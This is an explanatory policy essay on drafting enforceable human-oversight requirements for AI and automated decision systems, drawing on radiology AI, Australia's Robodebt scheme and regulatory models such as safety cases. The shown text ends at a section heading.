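# Specifying functional oversight requirements for AI systems in law and policy

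## What functional oversight is, and how it differs from compliance on paper

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. AI laws now commonly require this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Such requirements are easy to satisfy without achieving anything. A company can name a reviewer, commission a yearly audit and fit a stop button, and still catch no errors. Functional oversight can detect a problem, judge it, act on it in time and show that the action worked. Compliance on paper meets the wording of a rule (a document exists, someone holds the role, someone has signed) whether or not it prevents any harm.

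*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a hospital example in which software checks the CT scans of patients with head injuries for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. The radiologist on duty reads the scan with those marks in view, signs the report and can overrule the software immediately. Doing this well requires knowledge of anatomy, the patient's history and the software's weaknesses. For example, the software is less accurate when the patient has moved or had surgery, and calcium deposits can cause errors. A senior radiologist reviews past decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. Their work comes too late to help the current patient, but it can reveal patterns that no single reading shows, such as a rise in missed bleeds after the hospital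 changes its scanners. The clinical lead can suspend the software for a type of case, and a regulator can withdraw its approval. This arrangement works only if the people who find problems tell the different people who have the power to act on them.

Hospitals have good reason to use both AI software and radiologists to detect intracranial bleeds. In a study at several hospitals, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the software missed, and the software found all 12 that the radiologists missed. But the software's catches help patients only if radiologists take its flags seriously. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about a different bleed detector in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, and two said they trusted it when it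 contradicted their first impression. A radiologist who distrusts a flag may still look again, so the survey does not prove that radiologists disregard correct flags.

### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The software in the example is a system, and the difference between a system and a model matters in drafting. A model is a large mathematical function. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers until it gives good answers on example data, which here are scans whose correct reading is already known. The system is the model together with everything around it, including the program that prepares the images and the screen that displays the marks. Gaube and colleagues list among the possible failures a scan that never reaches the server where the software runs. The patient then gets no benefit from the model, even though it works properly. Evaluation means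 testing, for instance running the model on new scans and counting its errors. Deployment means putting the system to use. A good evaluation of the model provides little evidence of how the deployed system will behave in a particular emergency department at night.

The developer is the organisation that builds the system (the EU Act says "provider"), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the hospital. A single firm can be both. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, sometimes before any customer has it. A legal duty that begins with sale or release does not cover internal use.

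The head-scan software only offers an opinion, and a radiologist signs off before it affects the patient. An agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as writing and running computer code, and it may have taken twenty steps before anyone looks. Where several models or agents interact, Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible, and point to limits that engineers build in before deployment.

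### Oversight, control and audit

Monitoring is continuing observation of a system's behaviour against stated limits. An audit is a periodic examination against a stated standard, done by someone outside the team responsible and ending in a report. People also use the word more loosely. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) checked a bleed detector on a random sample of scans from 44 British hospitals, which is a sensible way to choose cases. The work may be sound, but it was not an outside examination, because the team came from the company that used the software and from an AI vendor. Intervention is any act that changes what a system does, such as correcting an output, restricting a use, or pausing, withdrawing or shutting down the system.

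Authors disagree about whether oversight includes the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues include both monitoring and intervention in their definition. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. In their account, control is operational, takes place before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and finds failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. They draw on research about company boards, which oversee managers without running the business. On this usage, a radiologist who overrules the software exercises control, while a senior colleague who reviews last month's cases exercises oversight. They concede that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, an inspector who rejects faulty goods at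 the end of an automated production line could be counted as part of the line or as an outside check on it.

The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to drafters. If a statute requires "oversight" and a court or company reads the word narrowly, the statute may produce only reports on harm already done. Manheim and Homewood themselves observe that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control. Functional oversight uses the wider sense of the word, which includes control, because the overseer has to act in time. Legislators who want to prevent harm do better to name the act (pause, correct, withdraw) than to rely on the word "oversight".

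### Detect, judge, act, verify

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then continue monitoring the altered system. Each step depends on the one before it, so doing one well does not make up for doing another badly.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software makes 100 dangerous errors in a year. The radiologists notice 90 of them, judge nine in ten of those correctly (81), and act in time on nine in ten of these (73). If the software's output instead usually arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, they may act in time on only one in ten of the errors they judge correctly. The hospital then stops 8 errors instead of 73, although its staff are as observant and well trained as before. If nobody verifies results, the hospital cannot tell which situation it is in.

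Real oversight arrangements fail at every one of these points. Automation can remove the means of detecting errors as a side effect. A British proposal, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays*, would let software clear healthy-looking images without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals would then lose the usual check of comparing the software's reading with the doctor's. Reports of harm are likely to be too few to replace that check, but having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images would restore some ability to detect errors.

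Automatic checks can also miss errors. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology tools commonly go unmonitored after deployment. They had five other models read 2,919 scans and counted how many agreed with a commercial bleed detector on each one. The detector was wrong on 592 scans. On 138 of those, all five models agreed with it, so the check would have given the radiologist more confidence in a wrong answer. These scans mostly showed very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble blood, the cases where a second opinion was most useful.

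Judgement suffers when alarms are too frequent. Of the 65 radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed, 20 said that false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Four admitted to looking less carefully after the software reported no bleeding, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The true number may be higher, because people often don't notice their own inattention. Some respondents also complained that the output came too late to act on, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it.

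Verification is the hardest step to do honestly. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, accept that hospitals cannot compute a tool's true accuracy in real time and suggest comparing its output with the radiologist's final report instead. This is practical, but if the software misleads the radiologist, the two will agree and the error will be counted as a success.

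### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer in the radiologist's position must meet four conditions to actually reduce risk.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning the power to change the outcome. How much power is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that assesses university applications, the ability to disregard its recommendation and report the problem may be enough. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or raising objections in a workplace that ignores them by default, does not count. The overseer also needs access to the relevant knowledge, including what the system is doing, what interventions exist and what each would bring about. This knowledge can be incomplete so long as it is sufficient for the task.

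Self-control, the third condition, means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion, alcohol and badly designed jobs all undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Replacing that person with a more diligent one would not help. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who oversees admissions software could use the power to override it to cause harm. More ordinarily, an overseer's aims can conflict, as when a hiring manager must correct the software's unfairness but also invite only the candidates it scores highest.

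On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An employer who names a reviewer but withholds the power or the information has therefore not made that reviewer morally responsible, even if the organisation chart lists them as responsible. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility.

Their account is a conceptual analysis, with no experiment supporting the list as a whole, and it doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting. A legislator has to decide that or appoint someone who will. Some of the remedies could also have opposing effects. A duty to explain every override might make reviewers more careful, or it might discourage them from overriding at all, and the legal worries of those 21 radiologists suggest that the second is a real possibility.

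### From the operator to the regulator

A radiologist could meet all four conditions and still be unable to see that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In the head-scan case, these layers roughly match the parties a statute would name.

| Layer | Party | What they examine | What they can do |
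|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Operator (the reporting radiologist) | One scan and the software's marks on it | Overrule the output, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Company (senior clinicians and safety staff at the hospital, engineers at the developer) | Patterns of error over weeks or months | Restrict or suspend use, retrain the model, redesign the screen |
| Compliance | Auditor | Records and performance, against a stated standard | Report findings |
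| Compliance | Regulator | Audit findings, incident reports, departures from approved use | Order changes, restrict or withdraw approval |

The fit is loose because the layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. A hospital's own compliance officer belongs in the third layer too. An audit changes nothing until somebody with power acts on the report. The layers also depend on one another for information. If radiologists repeatedly override the software and nobody collects the overrides, the safety staff have nothing to examine, and the regulator will learn of the problem from a patient who has already been injured.

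### Why paper and function come apart

The best evidence on this difference comes from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in broad terms, employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which the statutes did not prescribe. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) recounts that employers often gave these offices no real authority to change anything. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. The 2015 paper found that employers were much more likely to win where judges did this without examining whether the structures worked. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called the process legal endogeneity,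 in which companies' own idea of compliance spreads among them and ends up shaping the law meant to govern them. Court opinions are a selective record, and AI law is a different field. But judges deferred most when they had to rule on things they could not observe, such as an employer's motives, and they also cannot observe whether a person overseeing an AI system was really paying attention.

Power (1999) makes a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones, and Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Power argues that audits cannot deliver all that is promised of them, and that organisations make themselves auditable by formalising the procedures that auditors then check.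 Maltby (2007) rejected this sweeping thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, and Power has since published a self-critical account of its origins. A drafter needs only the narrower point that an auditor who confirms that a hospital has a written oversight procedure has not learned whether anyone ever caught a missed bleed.

Paperwork can still be useful. Krieger and colleagues also report research in which structures with tangible goals that employers were accountable for did bring more women and minorities into management. Documentation can expose a fault before it causes harm. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring system, they found two designated overseers, each of whom might have left the problem to the other. Without records, auditors and courts have little evidence to examine.

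Manheim and Homewood would have firms record, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, the conditions it relies on, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. Their example is a driverless car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions, which assumes that someone is there to notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries, it travels empty and the assumption no longer holds. A written record of that assumption gives whoever approves the delivery service a reason to stop and check, which a record containing only "fail-safe installed" does not.

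## The decisions a legislator must make in every oversight clause

A legislator can write a good oversight clause without knowing how a model works. The clause must specify who must be able to do what, by when, and how they will show that they can. If the law leaves these points open, the organisation under oversight will decide them, and it has an interest in choosing requirements that are cheap to meet.

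The table gives a weak and a usable wording of each of the eight decisions for the hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The numbers are illustrative.

| Decision | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | The hospital shall designate a responsible person. | A senior radiologist with power to suspend the software is on duty or on call whenever the hospital uses it. |
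| What they oversee | AI systems | The software, the link that carries scans to it, the screen that displays its marks, and the way staff use them |
| What information they receive | Relevant information | Each week: every scan that failed to reach the software, every disagreement between software and radiologist, every bleed that staff found later |
| What triggers action | Serious concerns | Two missed bleeds within 30 days on scans from the same machine |
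| What they may do | Raise the matter with management | Switch the software off for any scanner or type of patient, without asking anyone |
| How fast | Without undue delay | Within one hour of the trigger, day or night |
| How they prove the ability | The hospital shall maintain an oversight procedure. | Twice a year an outside examiner gives radiologists scans on which the software is known to be wrong, and publishes how many errors they catch. |
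| What follows if it is missing | The hospital shall take steps to improve. | The hospital stops using the software until it passes a repeat test. |

Naming an overseer in a law doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the decisions. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, requires any law that authorises automated decisions to nominate someone, by position, with ultimate responsibility for them. The standard formula treats the computer's decision as if that person, usually a minister or agency head, had made it. This gives a court someone to hold responsible, but that person may not have time to review each decision. One Australian scheme sent 20,000 automated letters a week. An agency head who checked them all in a 40-hour week would have had about seven seconds for each.

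It is safer to define the scope of an oversight clause by a decision's effect on people than by the technology behind it. A simple formula can do as much damage as an AI model. The independent Australian MP Kate Chaney points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that the federal government's mandatory AI policy does not cover most of its automated decisions, because fixed rules, rather than AI, produce them. It is also safer to include software that only recommends decisions. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Australian Attorney-General's Department lists arrangements in which a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it off with no analysis.

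A reviewer can lack the power to act even where the law provides for human review. Kate Chaney MP, who introduced a bill on automated decisions in September 2026, describes software that calculates support packages for older Australians from an assessor's findings. A person who thought the result was wrong could ask for a review, which might take up to 90 days. But the reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the answers into the same program. Nobody could change the result by hand. Shortly before Chaney introduced her bill, the government conceded an override, but only for "clearly incorrect" cases.

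Information, triggers and deadlines have to fit together. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring gets worse when warning signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what anyone can do. Deadlines should therefore depend on how quickly the harm builds up. Some triggers should oblige the overseer to act, so that there is no argument about whether the situation is bad enough yet. The overseer also needs a general permission to act, because nobody can list every failure in advance.

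### Pairing each duty with a check

Legislators could usefully copy systems engineers, who decide how to check a requirement when they write it. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* defines verification as a formal process of confirming by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a system satisfies its requirements. It also has a matrix that engineers use to set each requirement beside its verification.

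All four methods also apply to oversight. An inspector can read the rota to see whether a senior radiologist was on call. Analysis uses data to work out, for instance, whether the radiologists have enough hours to read the scans they receive. In a demonstration, the radiologist switches the software off while someone watches. A test measures performance under set conditions, for example by counting how many planted errors the radiologists catch.

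A drafter should rewrite any duty that none of the four methods could verify, such as "appropriate human oversight." An inspector with every record and unlimited time could not determine whether a hospital had provided it, because the phrase doesn't specify what to look for. Naming "test" as the method is not enough, because the clause also has to say who runs the test, how often, and what counts as a pass.

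People left to choose their own checks tend to pick the ones that are easiest to document. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into verification methods and sorts them into controls (processes, documents and safeguards) and tests of how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. Some of these controls could involve a demonstration, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures whether the people in charge notice errors. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive, so a regulator could add such a test.

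The four methods cannot verify every quality. No examiner can measure, for example, whether an overseer would stand up to a manager who wants the software kept on. The law can still remove some reasons to give in. It can bar performance targets that reward the overseer for letting cases through, and an inspector can check for such targets.

### A clause for a benefits agency

Suppose a government agency pays unemployment benefits and uses software to find people it has overpaid. A bill says that the agency "shall ensure appropriate human oversight" of this software. A fuller version of that clause might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

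1. This section covers every computer process, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence, that calculates a debt, proposes one, or selects people to explain a difference in their records.
2. A trained debt officer decides whether each debt exists. A Debt Reviewer, whom a parliamentary committee appoints, oversees the process as a whole. Neither has a target for the number or value of debts.
3. The officer sees the person's income for each fortnight, the source of every figure, the calculation and the person's reply. Each week the agency sends the Reviewer the number of debts, the number that rest on estimated income, the number of people who never replied, and every tribunal ruling and legal advice on the method, including drafts.
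4. The officer must reject a debt without evidence of what the person actually earned in each fortnight. Silence is not evidence. The Reviewer must stop the process if more than 5% of a monthly random sample of debts prove wrong, or if a tribunal rejects the method and the agency does not appeal within 28 days. If any legal advice casts doubt on the method, the Reviewer must ask the government's most senior legal adviser for an opinion within 14 days, and must stop the process if that opinion is unfavourable. The Reviewer may also stop it for any other serious reason.
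5. The officer may cancel or change any debt and may require pay records from employers. The Reviewer may halt letters, new debts and recovery, and only the Reviewer may restart them.
6. The officer decides before the agency tells anyone that they owe money. The agency pauses recovery on the day a person disputes a debt. The Reviewer acts within two working days of a trigger, and the agency carries out the order within one more.
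7. Before launch and every six months, an examiner independent of the agency secretly plants known errors among the officers' cases, times a real stop of the process, calculates whether the officers have enough hours for their caseload, and inspects what they see on screen. The examiner publishes the results. Officers must catch at least 90% of the planted errors.
8. An agency that fails any of these checks may not raise debts through the process until it passes. It may not collect a debt from the period of failure until an officer has decided it afresh.

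Paragraph 7 uses all four verification methods. The clause is expensive to carry out, mainly because an officer decides every debt. A legislature that wanted cheaper collection could let the software act alone where payroll records show actual pay for each fortnight, and require an officer's decision on all other debts. Some of the figures may belong in regulations, which are easier to change than a statute.

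### Robodebt under both wordings

Australia ran a scheme of this kind, known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, described how it worked. The welfare agency had long compared what people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. Where the figures differed most, compliance officers checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The agency asked people to explain the difference online. If they didn't, or if they only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt.

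Averaging fails when earnings vary. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. If the employer reported a full financial year, the software divides the A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns A$500 to each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing and truthfully said so. The student then appears to have been overpaid. Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

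The agency began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study, puts the final number of people with debts at 433,000. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

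A duty to "ensure appropriate human oversight" would probably have changed little. Since 2001 the law had allowed the department's secretary to have computer programs make decisions, so the agency could have named a responsible human and pointed out that people had a chance to correct the figures. From April 2017 it could also have cited, as ministers did, a report by the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government, which accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. The vague duty would have given lawyers an argument, since a court might have found that a process designed to avoid staff could not be appropriate. But somebody would have had to bring the case, and the Federal Court applications that ended averaging came only in 2019.

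The evidence rule in paragraph 4 of the fuller clause would have ruled out averaged debts from the start. This is weak evidence that the clause works, because the rule was written with Robodebt in mind and social security law already contained much the same rule, which nobody enforced. A fairer test is to remove the evidence rule and see whether the rest of the clause would have caught the problem.

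The clause would have caught the problem before launch. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Reviewer would have had to send that warning to the Solicitor-General, whose unfavourable opinion the department did not obtain until September 2019. The staffing calculation would also have left ministers with a much less attractive proposal to defend in 2015. If an officer needs half an hour per case and works 35 hours a week, 20,000 cases a week require about 286 officers, and the promised savings depended on doing without them.

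After launch, the monthly sample would very likely have stopped the scheme within weeks. The Royal Commission's overview gives no overall error rate, but Clarke and colleagues cite research that most recipients' earnings vary greatly over the year, and averaging produces errors when earnings vary. Tribunal members also set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases and kept using the method, which was easier because the rulings were not public. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. Either the tribunal rulings or the draft advice would have obliged the Reviewer to act.

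The rehearsal also exposes a flaw in the clause. Paragraph 3 relies on the agency to send the Reviewer honest information, but the Royal Commission found that senior officials had set out to mislead and impede the Ombudsman. The Reviewer should instead draw the sample from the agency's database and be able to read the agency's files and question its staff. The Royal Commission similarly recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and placing a legal duty on officials to assist.

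A government determined to repeal the clause could have done so however it was drafted, and the Royal Commission thought that preventing a repetition depended on the will of the government of the day. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Personal accountability was also slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission, appeared more than six years after averaging ended. Paragraph 8 therefore stops the process automatically, without requiring anyone to establish blame first.

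The Commission's recommendations range from precise to loose. One would require the department to finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it, or record why it had not. An inspector could quickly verify compliance. Another said that the government "should consider" a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. This caution is understandable because an inquiry can only recommend, but the government agreed only to consider the idea. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still promised to develop a framework for automated decisions. Chaney's bill would require a human override for high-risk automation, and the parliamentary tracking site OPAX lists it as before parliament.

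### The checklist objection

Critics argue that detailed clauses produce box-ticking. An agency could appoint the Reviewer, install the right screens, rehearse the stop and learn how to pass the examination without caring whether its debts are correct. The American employment cases support this worry, since judges came to treat having a grievance office as evidence of fair treatment. Detailed clauses also go out of date, because a threshold that suited one system may be useless for its successor.

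A vague clause still leads to a checklist, because someone has to turn it into practical steps. If parliament doesn't, the agency or its consultants will. The seven controls that Buscemi and colleagues list for human oversight illustrate what a general duty can become. A detailed clause at least lets parliament choose what goes on the checklist.

The kind of item on the list matters more. An agency can produce a procedure document without improving anything, but it is much harder to catch 90% of secretly planted errors without people who are really checking. An agency could still keep its sampled error rate under 5% by raising thousands of easy, correct debts to dilute the doubtful ones, so the Reviewer should also sample estimated debts separately. Parliament can keep the general duty alongside the specific ones, state that meeting the list does not by itself prove that oversight worked,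 and set a date for reviewing the numbers. These additions answer most of the objection, though it remains a good reason to strike out any item that a document alone could satisfy.

### Where to get technical help

Some questions in an oversight clause are political, such as how many wrong debts a country will tolerate. Others need expertise, such as whether a monthly sample is large enough to detect that many errors.

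Some legislatures employ people to answer the second kind of question. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, with a board split equally between the two parties. The office produced roughly 750 reports, which usually set out options and their consequences without recommending one. A major study could take two years, which critics thought too slow to fit the legislative calendar, and Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Congress never repealed the founding statute, so it could revive the office by restoring its funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that took over some of this work. Because its auditors can examine agencies' records, it is especially useful for checking whether an existing system works. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology,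 founded in 1989, is best known for four-page briefings that outside experts review before publication. The briefings are good for learning a subject quickly, but they won't supply a threshold for a particular clause.

Hearings are better for finding out what happens to people and for putting officials' answers on the record. In December 2016, about three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. It could see this without any knowledge of the software, but the scheme's designers had not consulted such groups. Hearings depend on access to documents. According to Clarke and colleagues, a Senate committee that investigated Robodebt complained that information had been deliberately withheld, whereas the Royal Commission issued 380 compulsory notices and obtained over 958,000 documents.

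An expert panel should set the numbers and the test methods. It should include a statistician, someone who has done the overseer's job, and someone who has investigated failures. Ordinary members can then test the draft against a past disaster, as above, by asking at each date who would have known, what they could have done, and whether they would have had to do it. A clause fitted to one failure may miss the next, so it is worth using at least two failures of different kinds.

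The people who know a system best often work for the firm or agency that the law is meant to restrain. Excluding them would waste their knowledge, but relying on them is dangerous. The department under investigation had considerable input into the Ombudsman's reassuring report on Robodebt. The government also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme and never took delivery of its critical report. A committee can reduce the risk by asking firms for evidence, such as error rates and records of past failures, while leaving the wording and thresholds to people the firms don't pay. It should publish what the firms submit and ask their customers, competitors and former staff what the firms left out.

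## What to fix in the statute and what to leave to regulators and standards

The clause for the benefits agency combined provisions with very different lifespans. The rule that silence is not evidence could stand for decades, whereas the 5% error limit is a first guess that somebody will want to change after a year. A legislator therefore has to decide what kind of rule each duty should be, and who will write the details and keep them current.

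### Four kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule tells a firm what to install or do. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, make a plan to manage them and follow the plan. Under a safety case regime, the operator must argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use, and may not run it until the regulator accepts the argument.

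The table applies each kind to the hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The figure is illustrative.

| Kind of rule | Example | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The screen hides the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. | Firms are alike, the technology is stable, and experts agree on the remedy |
| Performance-based | Radiologists who use the software miss no more than 2% of the bleeds in a test set that an outside examiner chooses. | The regulator can measure the result cheaply and early |
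| Management-based | The hospital lists the ways the software could fail, sets a limit for each, monitors them and corrects any breach. | Firms differ, and results are hard to measure |
| Safety case | Before first use, the hospital gives the regulator evidence that the software is safe with its own scanners, staff and patients. | A few operators could each cause a disaster, and the regulator employs people who can dispute the argument |

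Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, base the choice among prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules on whether the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and whether firms resemble one another and change little over time. If the result is measurable, a performance-based rule usually costs least, because each firm can look for its own cheapest method. If the firms are alike in these ways, the government can find one remedy that suits them all and prescribe it. If neither condition holds, the case for a management-based rule is strong, since firms understand their own operations better than officials do.

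American meat inspection went through this change. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each processing plant to work out where contamination could enter, choose points where it could control the hazard, set a limit for each point, and record what it did when a reading exceeded the limit. The department did not need to know the best process for every plant. Its inspectors could read the records and take their own samples, so they did not have to rely on the plant's paperwork alone.

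Cary Coglianese has since applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed barriers, and that management-based rules suit them better. The regulator still has to keep checking what firms do with the freedom these rules give them.

This is persuasive for AI as a whole, but legislators rarely regulate it as a whole. Where an examiner can count results, such as the wrong debts in a monthly sample or the planted errors that officers catch, a performance-based rule is better than a duty to have a plan. No regulator can measure how often a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) contributes to a catastrophe, because the acceptable number is zero and several years without one prove little. One statute can use different kinds of rule for different duties.

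### How the rules have worked in practice

New Zealand's leaky buildings were a failure of performance-based regulation. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that stated required results, such as outside walls keeping out enough moisture to prevent damage. Builders turned to cheaper designs with plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and, later, untreated timber frames. Water got in behind the cladding, could not drain or dry, and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. The political scientist Peter May blamed a lack of accountability for results under the new system in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003).

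A moisture meter could have measured the result, but the damp took years to show, and by then the builder had often wound up the company. Coglianese and Lazer's first question should therefore be narrowed to whether the regulator can measure the result before the harm has spread. A regulator can measure wrongly raised debts within a month. It may not be able to measure the harm in time when hiring software slowly narrows who gets interviews, so a performance-based rule there would also need an early test.

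The best numerical evidence on management-based rules concerns industrial pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals. Plants under the rules reduced their releases by roughly 30% more than comparable plants elsewhere, but the effect lasted only about six years, plausibly because managers find the easy savings in the first round of planning. A compulsory plan makes managers look for improvements they might otherwise not seek because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, the search itself costs money.

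Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, required firms to write a plan but not to carry it out, and kept the plans confidential. Planning alone still seems to have helped, but it may help less with AI oversight. A factory saves money by using less solvent, while a hospital that gives radiologists more time to check the software only adds to its costs. A statute that relies on plans should therefore require firms to carry them out and to revise them when a test or an incident shows that they are failing.

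Safety cases became compulsory for Britain's offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a standby pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when the other one failed. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent that mistake, and a government inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. Inspectors had been checking compliance with detailed rules, and Cullen wanted operators to show that they had found and controlled their own major hazards. From late 1995 no British installation could operate without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

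No platform fire or explosion in British waters has since killed nearly as many people. This is weak evidence, because such disasters were already rare before 1988 and much else changed after the inquiry. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, pointed out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that there was little data on whether safety cases work. She also warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

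Reformers designed safety-case requirements to prevent compliance on paper, but these requirements can also be met on paper. Fourteen people died when a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, although contractors and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the job as paperwork. They had left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified.

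Frontier AI developers resemble offshore operators in that there are few of them, their systems differ, and the worst outcomes are too rare to yield useful statistics. A safety case is therefore a reasonable choice for them, but a poor one for hospitals and councils, because no regulator would have time to read thousands of cases. Safety cases also require a regulator that is in a position to reject them, and assessors whose job is to look for the weakest point in the argument.

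### Dividing the work

Statutes are slow to change. Regulations, which a minister or agency makes under powers that a statute grants, are faster to change. Technical standards, which committees of specialists write, can go into the most detail.

The statute should contain whatever allocates power or protects a right: its purpose, who owes which duty, what the regulator may order, the deadlines, the consequences of failure, and how a person can challenge a decision. A regulator cannot give itself the power to stop a system, and officials should not be able to remove a citizen's right of review because it has become inconvenient. The purpose needs careful wording because regulators and courts will use it to interpret the rest of the statute. "To ensure that the agency detects and corrects wrong debts before anyone has to pay them" gives them much clearer guidance than "to promote trustworthy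 AI".

In the clause for the benefits agency, the statute would keep the evidence rule, the Reviewer's powers, the two-day deadline and the automatic stop. Regulations would set the 5% error limit and the 90% pass mark. A technical standard would explain how to draw the sample and how to plant errors that officers cannot recognise as tests. Parliament can also set bounds, for instance by letting the minister lower the error limit freely but requiring a vote to raise it.

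Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that writing today's technical safety standards into law would be a mistake because they will become miscalibrated or stop applying. He adds that the model may cease to be the right thing to regulate, since customers can change how it behaves after release. These are good reasons to leave technical content to regulators and standards bodies, but not to let them decide whether the duty exists or when it starts.

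### What happened when Europe's standards ran late

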